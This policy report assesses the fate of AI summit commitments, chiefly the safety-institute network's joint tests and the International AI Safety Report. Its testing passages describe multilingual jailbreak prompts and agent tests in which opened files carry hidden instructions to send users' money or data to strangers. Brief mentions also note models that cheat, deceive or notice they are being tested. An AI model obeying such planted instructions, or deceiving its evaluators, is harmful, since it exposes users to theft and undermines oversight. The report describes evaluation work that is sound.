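The governments at the New Delhi summit described the Trusted AI Commons as a "non-binding and voluntary collaborative platform" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*). Its tools would help people check whether an AI system behaves as it should. For example, a hospital could use one to send a medical chatbot hundreds of difficult questions and count how often it gives dangerous advice. Such tools already exist, but many are proprietary or require expertise to use.

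The idea for the Trusted AI Commons may be older than the declaration. Before the summit, an AI center at IIT Madras, a leading Indian university, scheduled a closed discussion on an "AI Safety Commons", according to CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*. It is unclear whether the Trusted AI Commons grew out of this.

The OECD became involved on 17 February 2026, two days before the date on the declaration. At a session in New Delhi, it asked developers around the world to submit open-source tools by 31 March. Its partners were the Indian organizers, Mozilla, Mistral AI, the UK AI Security Institute and ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source safety software. The OECD promised to feature selected tools in its existing catalogue, and said the submissions would also help shape the Commons.

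GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. According to the meeting summary (GPAI, 2026), the ministers named several key projects for the partnership, including one to expand the OECD catalogue through the call for tools and contribute to the Trusted AI Commons. The Commons has the clearest link to the OECD of any New Delhi output, since ministers from more than 40 countries took up a named project the day after the date on the declaration. They agreed to contribute to the platform but did not offer to build, fund or run it.

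The OECD's page on the call still described the Commons as "forthcoming" in June 2026. By early December, eight months after the deadline, there was no sign of a working Commons or a published list of the tools the OECD had selected. New entries appeared over the summer in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, including open-source software for testing and monitoring language models. None carried a label linking it to the Commons, so it is impossible to tell which came from the call. Some have little to do with testing AI, such as a program that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. The OECD states that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools, so a *trusted* commons would need someone else to check them.

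The verdict is *unclear* for both the platform and the OECD's contribution to it. It is too early to call either *lapsed*, and developers may have submitted good tools that the OECD has not yet announced. The OECD already had a catalogue and wanted more entries, so it would benefit from the call even if the Commons never opened. But no organisation is known to have taken on the platform itself, and work on it has produced little.

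India's record with similar projects gives some reason for doubt about the Commons. Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, says two earlier ones have had relatively modest results so far: a collection of examples of digital public services that began during India's G20 presidency, and a portal for cooperation on cybersecurity that India proposed at the UN. He argues that such collections appeal to Indian diplomats because they raise India's standing among developing countries without forcing it to take sides between the great powers. If he is right, India gained much of the benefit when it announced the Commons and has less reason to spend money on maintaining it.

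Basu's criticism applies only partly to the Trusted AI Commons, because he treats it as the same thing as the Global AI Impact Commons, a planned collection of AI uses. The declaration kept the two separate, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, and his examples more closely resemble the Impact Commons. The problem of upkeep applies to both, though, since someone has to keep removing broken tools and adding new ones after the summit.

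### Paris outputs that went to other bodies

The IEA was well placed to run the observatory on AI's energy use and had its own interest in the data. Its head, Fatih Birol, announced the project at the Paris summit and said the observatory would also track how energy companies use AI, Climate Action reported. The verdict is *unclear* because the announcement came two months before the planned opening in April 2025, and there is no later evidence of whether the observatory opened on time. There is also no sign of trouble.

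Enlit World's *Global sustainable AI coalition launched* lists the same observatory as one of the first initiatives of the coalition for sustainable AI, so anyone adding up the results of the Paris summit could easily count it twice. The coalition had 91 partners on 11 February 2025, including 37 technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The number of partners does not show that they have done anything together since, so the verdict on the coalition is also *unclear*.

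From the start, no organization was responsible for the network of observatories on AI and work. The OECD would have been a natural choice, since GPAI already had an expert group on the future of work, but the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, did not assign the network to the OECD. Labor ministries or research institutes may have connected their work without using the summit's name, so the status of this output is also *unclear*.

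### China and the limits of GPAI

China's absence is the main objection to giving the OECD more summit work. China has signed three of the four main summit texts and is home to some of the world's leading AI companies, but it belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. Russia also belongs to neither. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means*.

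GPAI reaches further than the OECD does, as the OECD's supporters can point out. India, which has more people than all the OECD countries combined, has the same rights in GPAI as France or Japan. But China is not a member, and at least 44 of the 90 states that support the New Delhi Declaration are also outside GPAI. Senegal is the only African member, and the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, does not belong.

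China could not easily join GPAI. A new member must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and win the agreement of every existing member, including the United States. The concept note for the merger also allows GPAI's members to admit a country as an observer or invite its ministers to discuss a particular subject, but this too requires consensus.

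The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. A catalogue of tools works well enough without China as an OECD member, because developers anywhere can submit tools, and one entry from August 2026 lists China among its places of origin. The Hiroshima framework has also spread beyond the G7. Its supporters include a Friends Group of 66 countries, according to CAIDP, and companies from India and Israel have published reports. None of the 60 reports comes from a Chinese organization, which is a serious gap in the information but has not stopped other organizations from reporting.

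Tracking what governments promised is more sensitive, because Chinese officials would have to answer questions from an office whose budget, rules and work program other countries control. The same is true for officials from dozens of other governments that endorsed the New Delhi text and have no more say in GPAI's decisions than China does.

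## What became of the network of AI safety institutes?

The network that leaders called for in Seoul still exists, and all ten founding members still belong to it. Its work has narrowed from AI safety in general to methods for testing AI models, and in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Because the members are government institutes and offices with their own staff, the network has never needed a summit host to keep it going, but it depends heavily on what the member governments want, above all the US government.

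### From two institutes to ten members

Without an AI safety institute, a government has to rely largely on what developers report about their own products. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, TIME reported, and other countries followed. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The British institute supports the International AI Safety Report.

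Leaders set out their ambition for a network in an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, went further and announced the network's launch at the same summit, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Her department and the State Department hosted the founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024.

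The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without signing the Seoul Declaration. Germany and Italy signed it but do not have their own seats.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement. Members planned to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, build common best practices for testing, develop shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and involve countries at all levels of development. Each priority is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which leaves members plenty of discretion.

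The founders also announced more specific work, listed in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. They agreed on a research agenda for synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made with AI, and governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million towards it. That total counts only the first year of a four-year South Korean program worth $7.2 million. The American share of $3.8 million was to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled in 2025, so it is doubtful that all of it arrived. In a joint statement, members agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility, and planned to work out how to apply them.

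The United States became the Network's first chair, and members left the details of governance and the meeting schedule for later discussion. As far as public documents show, the Network has no staff or budget of its own. Up to three institutes have led each joint test, and the others have contributed people, translations or test questions.

### Three joint tests

Members have published three joint testing exercises, all within the Network's first eight months. The members were more interested in learning how to test together than in judging particular models.

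| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and a knowledge test in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Requests for harmful help in 10 languages; a separate cybersecurity part | Singapore (multilingual part) |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models, used as agents | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity | Singapore (fraud and leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |

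Sources differ on who led the later two tests. The Australian Department of Industry also names Japan as a leader of both, and Britain as a leader of the second of the two, in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The table follows the reports on the tests themselves.

For the pilot, the three institutes deliberately used well-known public tests that were already easy for strong models. If they measured the same model in the same way, they should have got the same score. But their first scores on the mathematics test differed by more than five points, with Singapore lowest at 89.9 percent, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams compared their code and read the model's answers together,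 and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer can score zero on a question it was solving correctly. After the corrections, Singapore had 96.2 percent, the United States 96.4 and Britain 94.8.

The teams' scores on the reading test differed in a way that debugging could not fix. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. The teams used an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it contains). The American team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans were looking for the model's best performance. They had spent more time on their instructions and had asked the model to reason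 step by step, while the other teams gave it basic instructions. None of the three scores is wrong, but two governments could quote such figures for the same model and disagree about how capable it is.

The American team also ran the knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team provided worked examples only in English, which may account for part of the gap.

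The second exercise dealt more directly with safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages. A third model graded the answers, and staff who knew the languages checked its grades.

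The human graders found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

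The automated grader was less reliable than the institutes wanted. It disagreed with the human graders on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. Often a model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained the requirements for the sample and suggested consulting a professional. The automated grader passed this answer, but the human grader failed it because the model had helped the user.

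Differences in local law complicated the comparison further. Canadian staff judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe that copyright no longer did so. Vij and colleagues also caution that most languages had few graders and that the results come from a single run. They do not reveal which model got which scores, so the findings are of little use to anyone choosing between the two models.

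By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks in the part that Singapore led, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. In some, the user openly asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request is innocent, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In a third type, the request is innocent but risky to carry out. For instance, the agent has to post some tweets from a file, and one of them includes a password. An agent passes the first type by refusing, but it fails the other two if it refuses outright, because a useful agent should complete the task safely or ask for clarification.

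Few ready-made tests for agents existed, so staff rewrote questions meant for chatbots, changing "how can I do this" into "do this for me". They built imitation tools so that no real money or data could move, which made the tests safer but less realistic. Some existing datasets used a language model to simulate the tools. Its responses varied between runs, which would have made comparisons between languages unreliable, so the team wrote those tools by hand. France and South Korea ran their own variations, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

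Members did not have equal control over the three exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines every member's documented role and finds that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but another institute ran and scored them. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any exercise, and since Canada is wealthy, national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records cannot show whether either country chose this role. Automated scoring of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, yet the Kenyans, who could best spot the errors in Swahili, had little say over the scoring system.

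Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The members have not explained why they stopped.

### How "safety" left the names

Britain was the first to rename its institute, announcing in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, made the announcement. The institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and stop working on bias or free speech, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*, a Spanish version of a press report. Technology experts and civil society groups objected to the wider policy of moving closer to Washington, arguing that Britain overestimated what it had to offer and was cutting itself off from its European allies. Herman Narula, who runs the British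 AI company Improbable, thought the Americans mainly wanted access to the British market.

The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He claimed that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI kept several of its predecessor's technical tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It also gained tasks that fit awkwardly with an international network, such as assessing rivals' AI systems and opposing what the administration considers excessive regulation abroad.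 In 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

The United States was the only member missing from the third joint exercise, six weeks after Lutnick's announcement. Its involvement may have begun to shrink earlier. Adan and colleagues count it as a participant in the February exercise, but Vij and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the multilingual part.

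The Network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the need to keep pace with the technology. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described trust as the foundation of progress, and Adam Beaumont, the interim director of the British institute, promised "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". Neither statement mentioned the United States.

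Published criticism has focused on the British and American institutes rather than on the Network. The objection to Britain's policy could easily extend to the Network, since its new name suits a US administration that distrusts the word "safety". A more innocent explanation, which may also be true, is that the new name better describes the members' work, which had been on measurement since the pilot. In February 2026 the American institute published the Network's next results on its own website, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was at least participating openly again. The sequence suggests that the change of government in Washington was the main cause of the renaming, since no summit host had asked for a new name.

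### The first guidance for outside testers

The February results appear in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points on which members agreed and five on which they did not. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, that others should be able to repeat the test, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. They had not settled how much to publish, because full details help others check a test but can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. More detailed guidance was promised for later in the year.

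Members kept that promise in July 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, which test AI models for governments and businesses. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, often with the help of another model. Much of it builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guidance document, so American influence on the content remains strong even though Britain coordinates the work.

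Evaluators should first define exactly what they want to measure and then look for an existing test of it. They should avoid tests on which all the leading models already do well, check whether a model might have seen the questions in training, and grade every model by the same criteria. Whether to give every model the same instructions depends on the purpose, because an evaluator looking for a model's best performance may have to adapt them. The three institutes had diverged on this point in the 2024 reading test.

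The Network's most specific advice concerns adapting a test's instructions and settings to a model. If evaluators keep rewriting the instructions until the model does well on a set of questions, the final score may reflect fit to those questions more than real ability. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups. With a 200-question test, evaluators might study the model's behavior on 4 questions, use 146 to improve the instructions and settings, and keep the last 50 hidden until they measure the score they will publish. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

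Other recommendations come from lessons learned in the joint tests. Evaluators should check a sample of automated grades against human judgment, start with small trial runs, and record the model's version, all settings, and every input and output. They should report how uncertain their results are. They should read transcripts for signs that a model has cheated, perhaps by looking up the answers online, or has noticed it is being tested.

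The guidance excludes tests of safeguards and of agents, the subjects of the second and third joint exercises. It also excludes studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and of how much it would help a person carry out a task, which could be a dangerous one. Automated tests are a reasonable place to start, since new evaluators will probably use them first, and the guidance refers readers to other guidance on agents. But an evaluator could follow every recommendation and learn little about whether a model is safe to release.

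Some members have addressed the open questions in separate articles. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about priorities when money and time are short. The next joint guidance will give particular attention to agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

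### Who gets to test new models?

Shared methods are of limited use to an institute that cannot get the latest models. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. The US was a member of the Network, and the British institute was its coordinator. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

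The administration reversed the decision in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he was confident about the latest generation of models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology should be realistic about how permanent such an arrangement is (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Network played any part.

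The Bletchley plan for governments to test models before and after release counts as *kept* in Britain, because the institute there regularly tests models from the leading companies. Its access before release still depends on the companies' cooperation and the US government's consent. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest Mythos model from the institute without explanation.

### Ties to the summits, India and China

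At first, the Network followed the summits' timetable. NIST described the San Francisco meeting as a step toward the Paris summit, and the Australian government dates the second joint exercise to 10 February 2025, the day that summit opened. Since then, members have met alongside machine-learning conferences in San Diego and then Seoul. They also planned to meet at the New Delhi summit, but it is unclear what, if anything, they agreed there.

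Conferences suit the Network's technical work because many of the researchers it needs are already there and no summit host can change the agenda. However, they keep the Network away from the ministers who make promises at summits. Britain, South Korea and France, which organized the first three summits, are members of the Network, but India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are not. The Swiss members of parliament who want Geneva to support a network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation are asking for something close to the existing Network.

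India's absence is the hardest to justify on technical grounds. The institutes tested models in Telugu in their second and third exercises and added Hindi in the third, but no Indian institute took part. The Indian government had announced its own safety institute in January 2025, which made it a possible candidate for membership. Neither India nor the Network has publicly explained why India did not join, and the list of members in July 2026 was the same as at the founding.

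China is not a member either, although Mandarin was one of the test languages and China has some of the strongest AI developers. It seems unlikely to be admitted while one of CAISI's tasks is to assess the systems of foreign adversaries. Chinese evaluators can read the public guidance but have no say in its recommendations. Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, has called the Network one of the summits' most tangible policy innovations and suggested linking it to the UN's scientific panel on AI (Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

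### Did it do what it set out to do?

The verdict on the Network as a whole is *changed*. The institutes work together, as leaders at the Seoul summit wanted, but they now focus on measuring AI models and no longer present safety as their shared purpose.

Common testing practice has the best record of the four original priorities. It counts as *kept* because members carried out three joint exercises and published guidance that draws on their lessons. Shared interpretation of test results has *changed* into advice on how to run tests, since the 2026 guidance explicitly excludes interpretation. This omission is serious for governments because two institutes could follow the same procedure, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release.

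Progress on the research priority is *unclear*. Individual institutes publish research, but the reported topics of the 2026 meeting did not include synthetic content, and it is hard to tell what the money pledged in San Francisco paid for. Progress on inclusion is also *unclear*. Anyone can use the multilingual test questions and the guidance, but the Network has admitted no new members in two years, and Kenya remains its only African member.

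## How has the International AI Safety Report survived the changes of host?

The International AI Safety Report has survived mainly because no later host had to take it over. Britain commissioned it at Bletchley, and one British ministry has paid for it and supplied staff ever since. South Korea, France and India only had to provide an audience for it. The verdict is *kept*, because the first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul. The second edition goes beyond what governments promised. There is no sign yet of a third edition.

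### From one report to a series

The "State of the Science" report that governments agreed to support at Bletchley has changed its name twice. The interim version was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, according to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. It has been called the International AI Safety Report since January 2025.

| Publication | Date | Summit |
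|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Paris |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | None |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | None |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi |

Each edition summarizes published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can reduce them. It sets out how strong the evidence is but does not recommend policies. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in useless rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. Several companies acted without proof in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

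The two Key Updates are shorter papers on recent developments. The team introduced them because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Bengio similarly said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns about AI risks had been "only theoretical until this year", referring to early signs that models deceive, cheat and notice when someone is testing them.

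The second edition covers less than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, and focuses on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise with the most capable systems. These include cyberattacks, loss of human control, and effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

### How the team produces an edition

As chair, Bengio decides the report's final scope, selects the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting and convenes the advisory panel, according to *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He also promotes the findings at summits and in the media.

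The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, most of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then combined the chapters and sent the whole text to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No leading Chinese developer was among them, although two of the senior researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

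The advisory panel is the formal link to governments. Its members come from the countries invited to Bletchley, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI, and scientists and executives, such as Japan's nominee from Sony. Members give technical feedback and share the findings at home. Because membership follows the Bletchley guest list, at least 61 of the 90 states that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have no nominee.

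British officials modeled the process partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The most important difference is who approves the text. Governments must all approve the summary of each major IPCC report, line by line. The AI report's writers are supposed to seek consensus but can note dissenting views where differences remain, according to the UK government (2024). No government can therefore block publication, but governments also don't have to endorse the findings.

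The report's secretariat is split between the British AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. The 2026 edition lists nine staff members at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila. The secretariat serves only this publication and has no role in tracking other summit promises.

DSIT hired Mila to find, employ and pay the people needed for the report, from technical writers to proofreaders. A £200,000 contract covered the first full report and an interim publication, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The contract dates from August 2024, three months after the interim report came out, so DSIT either paid for that report late or meant a different publication. For the second edition, DSIT awarded Mila £720,000 for about ten months' work, ending on 31 March 2026. DSIT also set aside up to £62,820 for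 translation. The full cost is higher, because these sums exclude the salaries of British civil servants and the time of the panel and other reviewers.

### Who renews the mandate?

In practice, a British minister keeps the International AI Safety Report going. Bengio chairs it by direct ministerial appointment, and in 2025 the Secretary of State extended his term by 12 months so that he could deliver the second edition. The report still cites the Bletchley summit as the source of its mandate, but the later hosts did not have to renew it.

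Britain agreed with the participating countries that it would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", according to DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). DSIT (2025) told journalists that the choice of a home would take account of talks at the UN, the network of AI safety institutes and other forums. It set no deadline and named no one to make the decision. More than a year later, on 17 March 2026, Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that Britain "is secretariat" to the report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She did not mention a new home or a third edition.

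Mila's contract was due to end two weeks after her answer. By December 2026 there was no public sign of a new contract, a further extension for Bengio or a third report. That is weak evidence that the series has ended, because DSIT could be using a different kind of agreement or another funder could be involved. The timetable also leaves some time to arrange a third report. The ministry signed the first contract about five months before the first full report came out, and the second contract was due to start eight months before the second report. If a third report is to be ready in early June 2027, in time for Geneva, the first schedule would have a contract signed in January 2027 and the second would have one starting in October 2026. Preparations are therefore late only by the second edition's schedule.

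### Money, people or usefulness?

British funding, a constant team and usefulness to every host could each explain why the report has lasted. These explanations can't be tested equally well, because the host has changed three times while the chair and the ministry that funds the report have stayed the same.

British support has survived several changes that might have ended it. A Labour government replaced the Conservative one that had organized Bletchley. The new government renamed its safety institute, moved closer to Washington and refused to sign the Paris declaration. Yet it awarded a larger contract for the second edition than for the first. The two contracts may not cover the same work, so the increase does not necessarily mean greater enthusiasm, but the ministry could have stopped funding the report and did not. No other large funder is visible, so it is unclear whether the report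 could continue without this money.

Keeping the same people only partly explains the report's survival. Bengio stayed, but the lead writers changed. Wikipedia's *International AI Safety Report* credits the first edition to Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, while Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the second. Mindermann and Privitera advised Bengio while the second edition was being planned, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the team, so the new lead writers could ask them why they had made particular choices. Summit hosts have no comparable arrangement for passing on unfinished work.

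DSIT thought Bengio was essential. It gave its "unique relationship" with him as a reason for hiring Mila without competition, and argued that the writers had to be accountable to him through his own institute. DSIT had an incentive to say this, because officials who want to skip a competition have to argue that only one supplier is suitable. But it is plausible that many busy researchers agreed to take part because a Turing Award winner asked them. Bengio's role depends on the ministry, which appoints him for a limited period, so if British support ended, he would need a new mandate as well as new money.

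Hosts evidently influenced the timing of the main reports more than their content, so usefulness to hosts explains less of the report's survival than one might expect. France and India cared less about extreme risks than Britain had, and a team that wanted to please them would have given more space to their priorities. The first full report did cover the environment and bias, which suited the broad agenda in Paris, but the second edition dropped both before a summit with "Planet" among its three guiding principles. Bengio and his team narrowed the subject after consultation, partly to avoid repeating the work of other scientific bodies. They also published the Key Updates with no summit to present them at.

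The hosts still had reasons to welcome the report. It required little of them, gave their summits some scientific credibility and did not recommend specific policies. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second edition in which he connected safety with fair access to computing power and data. He could present the findings as support for India's agenda without asking for changes. A host that disliked the report could have refused to feature it, but the team could still have published it.

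It is harder to tell whether governments use the findings. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* introduces the second edition and names the Australian experts involved, which shows interest but not influence on policy. Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio did not expect treaties but hoped the report would inform conversations there, a modest aim that is hard to check. He also argued that informal coordination at such summits helps.

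### What happened when the United States withdrew?

The United States withdrew its support from the second edition, and the team published on schedule without it. In July 2025, the advisory panel's list still included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. The list in the finished report has no American nominee but keeps every other country and organization, so the panel shrank from 30 countries to 29, plus the three international bodies. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. Their reasons are unclear. They may have objected to the content, or to joining another international agreement when the US was leaving several.

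The US withdrawal shows that the report does not need the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, largely because its panel does not work by consensus. Under consensus rules like GPAI's, the United States could have stopped publication. The report lost political weight but little expertise, because American researchers from universities such as Stanford and Princeton continued to take part and American companies reviewed the draft.

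The report also kept "safety" in its title, although the network of institutes and the British institute that houses the report's secretariat had both dropped the word. The report needed only research from the United States, not the participation that the network needed for its work.

This has tested British support less than it seems to have. DSIT awarded Mila the contract for the second edition in May 2025, when the US nominee was apparently still on the panel, so British ministers did not have to decide whether to pay for a report that the US government had openly declined to back. They would have to make that decision for a third edition, and the British government wants close relations with the United States and depends on its goodwill for access to new American models.

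### The risk of a single sponsor

A report that depends on one sponsor can end when that sponsor loses interest. The contract and the chair's appointment covered only the second edition, so the British government could let both run out without cancelling anything or explaining itself to the next summit.

Relying on one government could also affect the report's independence. DSIT states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the first edition, and Bengio has full control over who writes. There is no evidence of British interference. But the British government appoints the chair for about a year at a time, employs most of the secretariat and pays the writers' contractor. This gives the chair some reason to avoid conflict with ministers, even if they never ask for a change.

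Another host could not easily step in at short notice. Switzerland's budget for preparing the content of the Geneva summit is a small fraction of what Britain paid Mila for the second edition. Several governments could share the cost, which would be minor for any of them, but they would first have to agree on who appoints the chair and where the staff work. Britain's promise to find the report a long-term home was meant to settle those questions. A new sponsor could start from the existing text, because Britain published it under a license that lets others copy and adapt it, but the license does not keep the staff or the panel together.

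The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a possible successor. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio is one of the panel's two chairs, so some of the experience could move with him. But the panel's scope is much wider, and a merged report might include less about the most advanced systems, which the British-funded team has specialized in.

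The two bodies may also compete for attention. The UN panel's next annual report is for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila. That is a month before the Geneva summit. If the third safety report appears on the usual schedule, governments will receive two scientific assessments of AI within weeks of each other, both with Bengio's name on them. British ministers could use the overlap as a reason to stop paying for the safety report.

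## What happened to the foundations and platforms launched in Paris and New Delhi?

The organizations launched in Paris kept working after France's turn as host ended. Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, has started making grants, ROOST has released open-source safety software, and the coalition for sustainable AI has gained government supporters. The platforms announced in New Delhi a year later had a weaker start because governments took note of them without naming anyone to run or fund them. It is too early to say whether they will last.

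| Output | Who runs it | Money | Latest known step | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI (Paris) | Its own board and chief executive | More than $400 million committed | First grants in June 2026, a chatbot in July | Kept |
| ROOST (Paris) | Its own board and staff | $27–28 million at launch | Coop 1.0 in June 2026 | Kept, as its founders' promise |
| Coalition for sustainable AI (Paris) | France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU | No separate budget known | Paper for the New Delhi summit, events | Kept |
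| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (New Delhi) | None named | None announced in the declaration | Text published | Unclear |
| Global AI Impact Commons (New Delhi) | None named | None announced in the declaration | Presented in February 2026 | Unclear |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions (New Delhi) | Participating institutions, no lead named | None announced in the declaration | Text published | Unclear |
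| Platform on AI for social empowerment (New Delhi) | None named | None announced in the declaration | In development in February 2026 | Unclear |

### Current AI

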